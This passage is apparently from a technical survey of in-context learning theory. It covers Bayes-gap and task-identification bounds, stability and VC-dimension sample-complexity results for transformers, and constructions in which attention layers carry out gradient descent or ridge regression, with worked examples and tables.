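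Wakayama and Suzuki call the first part the Bayes gap. In the hidden-number task from the first section, the plain average's error of 0.25 at k = 4 consists of a Bayes gap of 0.05 and a posterior variance of 0.20.

The proof doesn't assume anything specific to transformers, so the identity holds for any bounded predictor. The posterior variance is the same for every such predictor, and on average it never increases as the prompt gets longer.

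### How pretraining closes the Bayes gap

To bound the first part, Wakayama and Suzuki need a specific architecture. An encoder turns each example into m nonnegative features that add up to one. Uniform attention averages these over the prompt, and a decoder combines the average with the query. After pretraining on N sequences of p examples, the expected Bayes gap is at most of order

m^(−2α/d_eff) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

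up to logarithmic factors. Here d_eff is the number of input variables plus one for the label. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the Bayes-optimal prediction responds to small changes in the examples.

The first term comes from treating the features as a soft histogram. Dividing the space of possible examples into m cells gives cells of width about m^(−1/d_eff). Since the order of examples doesn't matter, the counts in the cells determine the Bayes-optimal prediction up to an error of about the cell width to the power α, and the first term is the square of this error. The second term is the error from fitting m features to pN predictions. The third term arises because all examples in a sequence share one task, so longer sequences cannot make up for too few sequences.

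With the best choice of m, the sum of the first two terms of the bound shrinks as (pN)^(−2α/(d_eff+2α)). For 5 input variables and α = 1, the exponent is −1/4, so halving that sum takes 16 times as much pretraining data. For 20 variables, as in Garg and colleagues' regression experiment, it takes about 2,900 times as much. The bound must hold for every smooth Bayes-optimal predictor, so it is no tighter for linear regression, even though linear regression is much simpler than most.

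The theorem holds only for uniform attention, because softmax makes the set of functions a model can represent much harder to measure. The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest possible training loss, which gradient descent may not do. Finally, it bounds the gap averaged over all prompt lengths from 1 to p, so an average of 0.01 over 50 lengths could include a gap of 0.5 at one of them.

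A separate theorem covers prompts whose inputs come from a different distribution than in pretraining. It bounds the change in the Bayes gap by a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two prompt distributions, which is the average distance examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

### The price of not knowing the type

The second theorem bounds the posterior variance for a mixture of J task types. If the true type has prior probability π and no function exceeds B in absolute value, then after k examples the average posterior variance is at most

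(minimax rate of the true type at k) + 5B² · [ ((1 − π)/π) · e^(−Dk/2) + (J − 1) · e^(−Ck) ].

In this formula, the minimax rate is the exact minimax error with k examples, including constants. D is the smallest average evidence, in nats, that an example gives against any wrong type. C is smaller when that evidence varies more from example to example.

The proof first uses the law of total variance to split the posterior variance into the average variance within each type and the variance between the types' predictions. If the wrong types have a combined posterior probability of w, they add at most B²w to the first part and 4B²w to the second, for a total of at most 5B²w. The rest is the variance within the true type, which cannot exceed the minimax error because a predictor's average error over a type's tasks is never above its error on the worst task.

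The remaining step is to bound w. In most prompts, the examples supply at least half the expected evidence, and the first exponential bounds w. In the other prompts, w could be as large as 1, and the second exponential bounds how often such prompts occur.

For the two normal tasks above, D = 1 and (1 − π)/π = 99, so the leading term is 99e^(−k/2). The log-ratios have variance 2, which gives C = 1/16.

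| Criterion, with prior 0.01 and 1 nat per example | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Expected log-odds reach 100 to 1 | 10 |
| Leading term, 99e^(−k/2), falls below 0.01 | 19 |
| Average posterior probability of the wrong task falls below 0.01 | 20 |
| Both exponential terms together fall below 0.01 | 74 |

The leading term alone is not a guarantee. At k = 20 it is 0.0045, below the true average of 0.0097, and it shrinks faster than the true average as k grows. Adding the second exponential makes the bound valid but nearly quadruples the number of examples it requires. With a thousand equally likely types and the same C, the sufficient number rises only to 185.

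D must be positive at every step, which is hard to guarantee because each type is a family of functions. A wrong type can adjust to the examples already in the prompt, so the evidence against it depends on how badly its updated prediction fits the next label. If the types are lines and quadratic curves, with lines included among the quadratics, the quadratic type can fit any line. When the true function is a line, its fitted curve approaches that line, so the evidence per example shrinks towards zero and the theorem does not apply. The predictions are barely affected, since both types end up with nearly the same line.

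Wakayama and Suzuki calculate the constants for comparing lines with series of functions that have no constant or linear part, where such imitation is impossible. Even in this case, their proof that D is positive applies only after an initial run of examples.

Their constants are very loose. One example is distinguishing the line y = x from multiples of 3x² − 1, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and all function values and prior variances at most 1. With a noise variance of 1, the formula for C requires about 360,000 examples to bring e^(−Ck) below 0.01. Reducing the noise variance to 0.01 raises the requirement to about 490 million, even though cleaner labels make a line easier to recognise.

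### What a trained transformer does

Wakayama and Suzuki tested the theory on a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer. Half the tasks were linear functions of five inputs, and the other half were linear functions of the inputs' hyperbolic tangents. They could measure the Bayes gap directly because the Bayes-optimal prediction can be calculated exactly for both types.

The gap generally fell as either N or p increased. Wakayama and Suzuki pooled the measurements and fitted the formula a + b(pN)^(−β) + c/N, which had an R² of 0.912, compared with 0.030 for a power law in N alone and 0.016 for one in p alone. These are weak comparisons, because a formula without p must predict the same gap for p = 5 as for p = 15. Comparing against a formula with separate terms for p and N would have been a harder test. They take the fit as support for the general form of the bound, but not for its exponents or constants.

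After pretraining on 12.8 million sequences of 15 examples, the transformer had an error close to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. After three or four examples, its error almost matched that of a Bayesian predictor told the correct type. These types were easy to tell apart, though. The weights had a mean of 3 in the linear tasks and −3 in the others, so labels for the same input usually had opposite signs in the two types.

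A harder experiment added a third type, based on signed squares of the inputs, and varied the noise. These are the mean squared errors at the lowest and highest noise levels:

| Noise (standard deviation) | k | Transformer | Bayes-optimal | Bayesian told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 23.94 | 22.43 | 6.12 |
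| 0.5 | 3 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

The first error column minus the second estimates the Bayes gap, by the identity. The second minus the third is the extra error from not knowing the type. At the lower noise level, this extra error is 77% of the Bayes-optimal error at k = 1 and 35% at k = 3.

Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that benchmarks with few examples mainly test identification, and that those with more also test learning within the type. The rows for k = 5 fit this conclusion only when noise is high. Ignorance of the type then accounts for 1% of the error, compared with 88% when noise is low. Five nearly clean examples almost determine five weights, so almost no within-task error remains. The wrong types have an average posterior probability of only 0.001, but their predictions can be far enough off to produce most of the error that is left.

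### The same cost in log-loss

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, divide the error into three parts. They measure log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. For M documents of T tokens each, an ideal Bayesian learner's average loss is exactly

irreducible loss + I(all documents; ψ)/(MT) + I(one document; θ | ψ)/T.

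ψ stands for what all documents have in common, such as the set of possible tasks, and θ for what is specific to one document. I is mutual information, the average number of nats that one quantity reveals about another. The irreducible loss remains even for a predictor that knows both ψ and θ.

The second term is the extra loss from having to learn ψ, and it shrinks as the total amount of text grows. The third is the extra loss from having to work out the current task, and only the current document can reduce it. After pretraining on enough documents, almost all the avoidable loss on a new prompt of τ tokens comes from the third term. If the prompt comes from one of J known tasks, that term is at most ln(J)/τ.

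The bound holds because a mixture of J equally likely tasks gives any text at least 1/J of the probability that the true task gives it, so the mixture's total log-loss is at most ln J higher than the true task's. For a thousand tasks, the difference is at most 6.9 nats over the entire prompt, or an average of 0.069 nats per token if the prompt has 100 tokens.

With unequal priors, the total expected extra log-loss is at most ln(1/π), where π is the prior of the prompt's task. For a prior of 0.01 this is 4.6 nats, so at most 46 tokens can have an expected extra loss of 0.1 nats or more. The bound doesn't require a separation condition, because confusing near-identical tasks adds little log-loss.

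The two results agree for well-separated tasks. If the extra loss at each token shrinks exponentially, its sum stays finite and its average over τ tokens falls as 1/τ. But the average doesn't show which tokens account for the extra loss, and in a few-shot prompt most of it may come from the labels.

The decomposition of Jeon and colleagues also assumes an ideal learner, so it has no equivalent of the first term in Wakayama and Suzuki's bound, which allows for a network that cannot represent the Bayes-optimal predictor. Jeon and colleagues extend their analysis to imperfect learners in an appendix.

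Jeon and colleagues model each pretraining document as coming from one transformer in a very large collection, with some transformers chosen far more often than others. The number of different transformers that produce M documents grows roughly as R · ln(1 + M/R), where R controls how concentrated the choices are. With R = 100, a million documents would come from only about 920 transformers. A learner could then see more than a thousand documents from each transformer on average, after which a prompt only has to indicate which transformer applies.

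### Instructions and ambiguous examples

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) adds instructions to the Bayesian calculation. An instruction shifts the log-odds once, by ln [P(instruction | A)/P(instruction | B)], while the evidence from the examples keeps growing as more are added. An instruction that favours the wrong task by 1,000 to 1 shifts the log-odds 6.9 nats towards that task. At 1 nat per example, seven examples offset this on average.

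They prove that, for distinguishable tasks, the ideal prediction still converges exponentially fast in k whether the prompt contains a correct instruction, a wrong one, or the same wrong one repeated with every example.

The proof doesn't extend to prompts that pair each example with a different wrong instruction, because each new example adds misleading evidence, and the total can grow as fast as the evidence from the labels. For this case, Tong and colleagues derive an upper bound that stays above zero however many examples there are. The bound may be loose, so it doesn't settle whether the instructions keep their influence.

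In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight language model, between 1 and 50 examples of three-digit addition and measured how sensitive its output was to the operator symbols. When the examples used the correct plus sign, sensitivity stayed near zero. When every example used a multiplication sign instead, sensitivity started high and declined with more examples. When the wrong operator varied at random between examples, sensitivity increased with more examples.

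The choice of examples also matters. Tong and colleagues point out that "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both the rule "name the capital" and the rule "name the largest city". Such examples do not change the odds between the two rules, even though the rules give different answers for the United States. Adding "Australia → Sydney" would resolve the ambiguity, because it fits only "name the largest city". If the two rules agreed for four countries in five, ten randomly chosen examples would all fit both rules 11% of the time.

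Tests with eight examples compared ambiguous examples with ones that pointed clearly to a single rule. The clear examples raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model from 20% to 60% on a task linking countries to sports, and from 65% to 85% on one linking companies to people. A smaller Qwen model also improved on both tasks.

### Near-identical tasks and continuous families

If a label is 1 with probability 0.51 in one task and 0.50 in another, each example gives on average only 0.0002 nats of evidence, so the expected log-odds take about 23,000 examples to move from even to 100 to 1. But a model that settles on the wrong task predicts a probability that is off by only 0.01.

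Wakayama and Suzuki's bound adds up to 5B² per unit of posterior probability on a wrong type, however similar that type's predictions are to the true type's. Slow identification hurts predictions when tasks have similar answers on the examples but different answers on the query, as can happen with naming a country's capital and naming its largest city.

In a continuous family, such as all lines through the origin, no positive D separates the true task from all the others, and identifying the task becomes part of within-task learning. For families with many or infinitely many types, Wakayama and Suzuki suggest replacing the count J with a measure of complexity, such as the number of tasks needed to approximate all the others.

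Jeon and colleagues do something similar for log-loss. They ask how many nats it takes to describe the task accurately enough to keep the extra loss per token below ε. The average extra loss is then at most that number divided by the length of the prompt, plus ε.

For the simplest continuous case, normal data with an unknown mean, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) note in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* that the average extra loss exactly equals the mutual information between the mean and the data, divided by the number of observations. In the hidden-number task, this information is ½ ln(1 + k) after k examples, or 2.3 nats after 100. It keeps growing with k, whereas for J separate tasks it cannot exceed ln J.

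*A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (Liu, Tang and Huang, 2026) studies the error at the query itself when the task has q continuous parameters. For large k, the expected KL divergence between the true label distribution and the model's is approximately r/k, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many examples. By contrast, in the earlier pair of normal tasks, about nine more examples reduce the probability of the wrong task tenfold once k is large.

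The coefficient r depends on how well the examples suit the query. For a broad class of distributions called exponential families, it is

r = ½ · tr(F_query · F_examples⁻¹),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Each F is a Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the label distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, and F_examples is the average over the prompt. If the two matrices are equal, r = q/2. A task with 20 parameters then has an expected divergence of about 0.1 nats at k = 100 and 0.01 at k = 1,000.

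Liu and colleagues show that r is at least q/2, and can equal it, if the examples are no more informative overall than the query, as measured by the determinants of the two matrices. Suppose there are two parameters and the query depends equally on both, but the examples carry four times as much information as the query about one and a quarter as much about the other. The determinants are equal, but r rises from 1 to 2.1, so the prompt needs about twice as many examples for the same error.

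These results assume that the model computes the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter values that make the labels in the prompt most probable. Liu and colleagues report no experiments testing whether a trained transformer does this.

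## What follows from treating the whole transformer as a learning algorithm?

Li and colleagues treat each setting of a transformer's weights as a separate learning algorithm, and ask how much data pretraining needs to pick a good one. They don't specify what the model computes, whereas Wies and colleagues' theorem and its successors compare a pretrained model with Bayesian inference, and Liu and colleagues assume that the model computes a maximum-likelihood estimate.

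In the linear-attention layer from the first section, for example, each value of the matrix Γ gives a different algorithm for estimating a slope, and pretraining selects the value that suits the pretraining prompts.

Li and colleagues model pretraining as empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the weights with the lowest average loss on the training data. Each of M tasks supplies one sequence of p examples, and the model predicts every label in the sequence from the examples before it. The training loss is

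(1/(pM)) · Σₜ Σᵢ loss(yₜᵢ, prediction from the first i − 1 examples of task t).

With 1,000 tasks and 40 examples each, the average is over 40,000 predictions. This is ordinary statistical learning with whole algorithms in place of rules. It isn't obvious, though, that 40,000 predictions provide as much information as 40,000 data points.

### Dependent predictions and the stability condition

Sequences from different tasks are independent, so a standard argument that treats each sequence as one data point gives an error bound that shrinks as 1/√M. Li and colleagues want a bound that shrinks as 1/√(pM), which is harder to prove because predictions within a sequence share examples. The first example is in the prompt for all 39 later predictions, so if it is misleading, they may all be wrong.

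Algorithmic stability limits this effect. The algorithm is stable if replacing any one of the k examples in a prompt with any other input and label changes its expected loss on a random query by at most K/k, where the constant K doesn't depend on k.

Averaging the labels is stable. If labels lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is the absolute error, replacing one example changes the average, and therefore the loss, by at most 1/k, so the condition holds with K = 1. Copying the last label is unstable, because replacing that example can change the loss by nearly 1 in a prompt of any length. Li and colleagues assume losses between 0 and 1, so the condition restricts an algorithm only on prompts with more than K examples.

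The proof follows a forecast of the average loss on one sequence as its examples arrive.

1. Let Xᵢ be the expected average loss given the first i examples. X₀ is the true expected loss, and X_p is the loss that training actually records. This forecast is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value.
2. Example i affects the forecast directly through the loss on its own label, which contributes at most 1/p. It also affects later predictions. By stability, its effect on a prediction from j examples is at most K/j, and these effects add up to about K ln p, or (K ln p)/p in the average.
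3. Each step of the forecast is therefore at most (1 + K ln p)/p. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a martingale with small steps can drift, bounds the probability that the recorded loss is off by τ or more at 2 exp(−pτ² / (2(1 + K ln p)²)).
4. Averaging over M independent sequences multiplies the exponent by M, up to a constant.

This covers one algorithm chosen in advance, whereas pretraining searches among infinitely many. Li and colleagues handle that with a covering number 𝒩(η), the number of algorithms needed so that every other one is within η of one of them. A union bound over this finite collection then works as it did for conjunctions. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess risk is at most

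4Lη + 2(1 + K ln p) · √( ln(𝒩(η)/δ) / (c·p·M) )

for any η. L limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and c is an unspecified constant. For a network with W weights, ln 𝒩(η) is roughly W ln(1/η), so the bound is of order √(W/(pM)), up to logarithms and K. If tasks supply several sequences each, the total number of sequences N takes the place of M.

Li and colleagues compare the trained transformer with the same transformer under the best setting of its weights, both on new sequences from the M pretraining tasks. For new tasks from the same source, their bound shrinks only as 1/√M, however long the sequences are.

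### Is the factor p worth having?

The simple 1/√M bound doesn't depend on K. Up to constants, the stability argument improves on it only if p is larger than (1 + K ln p)². With K = 1 and p = 40, that square is about 22, so a sequence of 40 examples counts as fewer than two data points. With K = 10, the stability bound is worse than the simple one even for sequences of 1,000 examples.

Suppose a transformer can run any of ten learning methods, and the best one depends on the length of the prompt. Choosing a method separately at each of 40 lengths gives 10⁴⁰ combined algorithms, whose natural logarithm is 92, compared with 2.3 for a single choice among ten. Li and colleagues point out that the factor p cancels this increase when K is small and sequences are long, so adapting to every length needs no more tasks than a single choice would under the simple bound, apart from the terms in K.

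They also tested whether training on all positions matters. Using 6.4 million linear regression tasks with 40 examples each, they trained one transformer on every position and others on only ten positions, such as 1 to 10 or 31 to 40. The first learned linear regression, but the others failed even on the positions they had trained on. This supports training on whole sequences, but it isn't good evidence for the rate, because using a quarter of the predictions should only roughly double the bound, which wouldn't explain outright failure. More likely, gradient descent didn't find good weights, a possibility the theorem excludes by assumption.

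### How large is the proved constant?

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with D layers is stable with

K = 2L · ((1 + G)e^G)^D,

where G limits the attention weights. When every token vector has length at most 1, attention scores lie between −G/2 and G/2, so softmax can give one token at most e^G times as much weight as another.

Changing one token affects a layer's output in two ways. The token passes on its own change, with a share of the attention of at most e^G divided by the number of tokens. It also alters the attention scores, which adds up to G times as much again. Together these give the factor (1 + G)e^G, and each layer multiplies the change it receives by this factor. With L = 1, the constant is:

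| G | Largest ratio of two attention weights | K for 1 layer | K for 3 layers | K for 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 30 | 105,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 11 | 321 | 1.3 billion |
| 2 | 7.4 | 44 | 22,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The exponential dependence on depth is prohibitive even for typical transformers, although Li and colleagues disagree because these have only 12 to 48 layers. At G = 1 and 12 layers, K is 2(2e)¹², the 1.3 billion in the table, so the stability condition is empty for any prompt with fewer examples than that. At 48 layers, K is about 4 × 10³⁵.

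The excess-risk bound is correspondingly loose. In one experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer model with 9.5 million weights on 32 million sequences of 40 examples. If we set c to 1 and ignore the logarithm in the covering number, the bound for K = 1.3 billion is about 850 million, though the loss cannot exceed 1. Getting the bound below 1 would take about 10²⁷ training examples, compared with the 1.3 billion they used. Even with K = 1, the bound would be 0.81, so a better stability constant alone would not make it informative.

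Some dependence on G is unavoidable. Li and colleagues construct an attention layer in which one earlier token matches the query and the rest are unrelated to it. In a prompt of 81 tokens, the matching token gets a third of the attention if its score is 4.4 higher than the others, so changing that token changes the output substantially. The required difference in scores grows only logarithmically with the prompt's length.

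This matters because attention is well suited to looking up a matching example. A lookup can still meet the stability condition, which averages over queries. If there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, replacing one stored pair affects the output for at most two of them. But Li and colleagues' proof bounds the change for each query separately, so having few affected queries does not improve the bound.

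### How stable are trained transformers?

Li and colleagues also measured stability directly. They trained 12-layer transformers on four kinds of function of 20 variables: linear functions, linear functions of only three of the variables, small decision trees and small neural networks. In each prompt, they replaced the first example with a random new input and an output with the wrong sign. For all four kinds, the damage shrank noticeably as prompts grew beyond a certain length. Li and colleagues say that checking whether it shrinks as 1/k would require longer prompts.

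The models trained on noiseless linear functions were most sensitive when the number of examples was close to the number of variables. At that point the examples barely determine the coefficients, so a small error can have a large effect. With one variable and one example at x = 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the label changes the estimated slope by 2. Training on noisy labels made the models more stable, probably because they learned to fit the examples less exactly.

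These results suggest that trained models are far more stable than the proved K implies, but they can't simply replace K in the theorem. The tests changed only the first example and picked the replacement at random, whereas the condition covers the worst replacement at any position. The theorem also requires every algorithm in the class to be stable, including those with weight settings not chosen in pretraining. One could limit the class to stable algorithms, but pretraining would then have to search only among those.

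The proof is also for a simplified architecture without residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The transformers in the experiments do use these connections.

### Prompts from dynamical systems

Li and colleagues extend the theorem to prompts that record a system changing over time, where each state is a function of the previous one plus noise:

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ) + noise.

The task is the function f, and the model predicts the next state. The examples are dependent even when f is known, because the noise at each step affects every later state.

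The extra assumption is that the influence of the system's starting state fades over time. If two trajectories start from different states and receive the same noise, the distance between them after i steps must be at most C·ρⁱ times the initial distance, with ρ below 1. The bound then keeps its form, but K grows in proportion to C/(1 − ρ). For C = 1, this factor is 10 when ρ = 0.9 and 100 when ρ = 0.99, so learning needs far more data when the influence fades slowly.

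In an experiment with linear systems, a transformer predicted better than least-squares methods that used the last one to four observations. The theorem doesn't cover this case because its proof requires the full ten-dimensional state, and the model received only four numbers computed from it.

### Why the theorem gives no value for k

A model with zero excess risk only matches the best algorithm in its class, and the theorem doesn't give that algorithm's error. If the best algorithm for the hidden-number task is Bayes-optimal, its error after k examples is 1/(k + 1), so reaching an error of 0.05 takes 19 examples. That number comes from analysing the task, not from the theorem. A harder task could require 19,000 examples even if the theorem still guaranteed zero excess risk.

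Like Wakayama and Suzuki's bound, the theorem also averages over prompt lengths, so it can hold even when the model fails at the length a user cares about or on rare tasks. Li and colleagues list guarantees for individual tasks and specific prompt lengths as an open problem.

### A martingale bound without K

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) also use a martingale argument in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, but their bound has no stability constant. They ask how well the model would predict if each context in the training text stayed fixed and only the next token were redrawn. Earlier tokens can't affect this comparison by changing later contexts, so the indirect part of step 2 in Li and colleagues' proof doesn't arise.

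The size of the model after compression plays the role of ln|H|. The bound on the loss per token is the training loss plus

Δ · √( (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of training tokens, Δ is the range of the loss, and ln(1/P) is roughly the compressed size in bits times ln 2. For LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, compressed to 2 bits per weight and evaluated on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root is about 0.20. If the loss has a range of 18 bits, the penalty is 3.6 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens costs 15 bits, which leaves room for a meaningful guarantee, and Lotfi and colleagues obtain one for this model.

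*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens such bounds by accounting for the variance of the loss. When model size and training data grow in proportion, the bound on the gap between training and expected loss shrinks, because the loss varies less in larger models and compression reduces their accuracy less.

Lotfi and colleagues' bound applies only to contexts that occurred in training, so it doesn't cover a user's new prompt. Li and colleagues need K because their guarantee covers fresh sequences, in which the earlier examples change too.

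### How much data does it take to fit the weights?

Another approach is to treat a transformer as an ordinary classifier that takes a whole sequence as input and outputs one label. The relevant measure is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "1 if x is above t" can label a single point either way, but they can't label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many such rules. In PAC learning, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|, and the number of examples needed is roughly the VC dimension divided by ε.

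*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension of transformers with D layers, W weights and T input tokens. The upper bound is of order D·W·log(TW), and some architecture within these limits has a VC dimension of at least order D·W·log(TW/D).

The proof assumes hard attention, which puts all the attention on the highest-scoring token, or splits it equally if several tie. Once the ranking of the scores and the on/off state of each unit are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the model's weights. The upper bound comes from counting how many combinations of rankings and states the weights can produce.

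For the lower bound, the tokens store every possible pattern of labels, and the weights store the address of one pattern. For example, eight tokens can hold all eight patterns of three labels, so one address sets three labels at once. Repeating this lookup in each layer, for a number of groups proportional to W, gives the product of D, W and log T.

For the 12-layer model with 9.5 million weights and 81 tokens, D·W·ln(TW) is about 2.3 billion, leaving out unspecified constants. Each data point is a complete labelled sequence, so this figure is an amount of pretraining data. The number of examples in the prompt affects it only through T, and doubling T raises it by about 3%.

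Li and colleagues' model learned linear regression from 32 million sequences, far fewer than 2.3 billion. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to the hardest functions that such a network can represent, because linear regression is much easier.

If a model writes T′ intermediate steps before the answer and the training data include all of them, the number of sequences needed has the same form, with T + T′ in place of T. Matching every step is nearly optimal, but in the worst case a sequence with many steps does not count as many data points. The lower bound uses tasks whose intermediate steps are the same whatever the answer is, so they give no information about the final label. Li and colleagues can count each position as a data point because they bound the average loss over all positions, not the error on the last one.

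### Softmax, finite precision and longer sequences

The VC bound doesn't extend to softmax attention. For softmax with unrestricted weights, the best known bound grows polynomially with T instead of logarithmically.

Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, remove the dependence on length for softmax transformers with bounded weights, but their error bound shrinks very slowly. With N labelled sequences, it is of order (ln ln N / ln N)^(β/(d+2)), where d is the token dimension and β measures the smoothness of the target. For β = d = 1, going from a billion sequences to a billion billion reduces the bound by only 15%. They also assume that neighbouring tokens are close together, which is true of a finely sampled physical signal but not of independent examples in a prompt.

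A simpler solution is to assume finite precision. If each of 9.5 million weights takes one of 65,536 values, the class is finite, ln|H| is at most 105 million, and the PAC formula gives about 1.1 billion sequences for ε = 0.1. This also works for softmax. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves a bound of this form for any learner that fits all its training data.

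The bound is better for a learner that draws weights at random until it finds a setting that fits the data. Simple functions correspond to more weight settings, so this learner favours them. The main term then grows with the width of the trained network times the width of the smallest network that could perform the task, instead of with the square of the trained network's width. For widths of 256 and 8, the product is 2,048, while the square is 65,536.

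Henry and colleagues also address sequences longer than those in training, which Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. Their guarantee requires training strings to reach a threshold length, and training takes far more strings if they only just reach it. With two symbols and a threshold of 10, using random strings of length 10 multiplies the number needed by 1,024. At length 20, the factor is 1.7. In their experiments, fewer, longer strings also worked better for the same total number of tokens.

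The threshold they prove for real architectures is much larger than 10. One version grows exponentially with the width of the attention heads, and the other with the number of layers plus the number of symbols. They study strings of symbols without positional information, so the result doesn't directly show how well a model trained on 40 examples per sequence can use a prompt with 80 examples.

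## Which learning algorithms can a transformer run on its prompt, and does training find them?

The stability theorem of Li, Ildiz and colleagues does not establish which algorithm a trained transformer runs. If the algorithm were a familiar method such as least squares, existing statistical results would give the number of examples it needs.

Much of the work on this question starts from experiments by Garg and colleagues. They trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each of several classes of functions with 20 inputs, and compared it with methods designed for that class. They scaled the error so that always answering zero scores about 1.

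| Class of functions | k | Transformer's error | Error of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, only 3 inputs matter | 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 (Lasso) |
| Linear, only 3 inputs matter | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (the same kind of network, trained on the examples) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |

Lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero. XGBoost is a program that combines many small trees. It does much worse than the transformer partly because it lacks the information that the target trees depend only on the signs of the inputs, which the transformer could learn in pretraining. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost the signs, its error fell to 0.31, still well above the transformer's.

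They also ruled out that the model for ordinary linear functions was looking up memorized functions. Even the best match among its 32 million training functions would have left an error of about 0.2, while the model's error at k = 40 was under 0.001.

One of their weaker baselines for linear functions estimates the weights by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ. Its expected error at k = 40 is 0.53. A single linear attention layer can compute this estimate, which amounts to one step of gradient descent.

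### One layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly moving the weights a short way in the direction of steepest decrease. For a linear rule w·x with loss (1/2k) · Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², one step with learning rate η is

w ← w + (η/k) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Starting from w = 0, the prediction for a query x after one step is

(η/k) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, give attention weights that compute exactly this. Each token holds an input together with its label. The matrices that produce the scores keep only the input, so example i gets the score xᵢ·x. The matrix that produces the values keeps only the label. The layer multiplies each label by its score, sums the results and multiplies the sum by η/k. In the notation of the first section, this is linear attention with φ(x)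 = x and Γ equal to η times the identity matrix.

Suppose the true weights are (2, −1). The prompt has two examples, (1, 0) with label 2 and (1, 1) with label 1, and the query is (1, 2), whose correct label is 0. The scores are 1 and 3. With η = 1, the layer outputs (2·1 + 1·3)/2 = 2.5.

That is a poor answer, but a second layer can improve it. While computing its prediction, the first layer replaces each label with its residual, which is the label minus the updated weights' prediction. One step of gradient descent gives weights of (1.5, 0.5), which predict 1.5 and 2 for the two examples, so the residuals are 0.5 and −1. A second layer with the same weights as the first computes (0.5·1 − 1·3)/2 = −1.25 and adds this to the first prediction, giving 1.25. Two steps of gradient descent give the same prediction.

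| Layers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (correct answer: 0) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.009 |

Progress is slow because the two inputs point in similar directions. The condition number κ measures this. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, and here it is 6.9. If κ were 1, a single step with the right learning rate would give the exact answer.

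Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, prove similar results for transformers with softmax and standard feed-forward layers. A fixed number of layers can perform a gradient step on one example, using token vectors of length proportional to the number of variables d. With vectors of length proportional to d², a fixed number of layers can instead update the exact solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. With a negligible penalty, two such updates solve the worked example above, whereas gradient descent takes 26 steps to get within 0.01.

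### From the algorithm's sample complexity to the model's

A transformer whose predictions always stay close to an algorithm's needs almost the same number of examples as the algorithm. If their predictions never differ by more than η₀, and the algorithm's root-mean-square error after k examples is r(k), then the transformer's error is at most r(k) + η₀ by the triangle inequality.

With 20 standard normal inputs and label noise of variance 1, least squares on k examples has an expected squared error of 20/(k − 21), not counting the noise in the query's label. It needs 221 examples to reach an error of 0.1. A transformer whose expected error is within 0.01 of that of least squares is guaranteed to reach 0.1 with 244 examples.

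The remaining question is how large the transformer has to be. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, answer it for several standard methods, using attention with a ReLU (which sets negative scores to zero) instead of softmax. For ridge regression, three attention heads per layer and

⌈2κ · ln(B/(2η₀))⌉ + 1 layers

are enough to keep every prediction within η₀. B is an upper limit that depends on the size of the inputs and weights, and κ now includes the ridge penalty, which lowers it. The guarantee covers only prompts whose condition number is at most κ.

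For B = 20, η₀ = 0.01 and no penalty, the formula gives 43 layers when κ = 3, a typical value for 221 examples of 20 variables. With 40 examples, κ is typically about 24, and the formula gives 333 layers. Longer prompts therefore reduce the number of layers the formula requires, in addition to making estimation easier.

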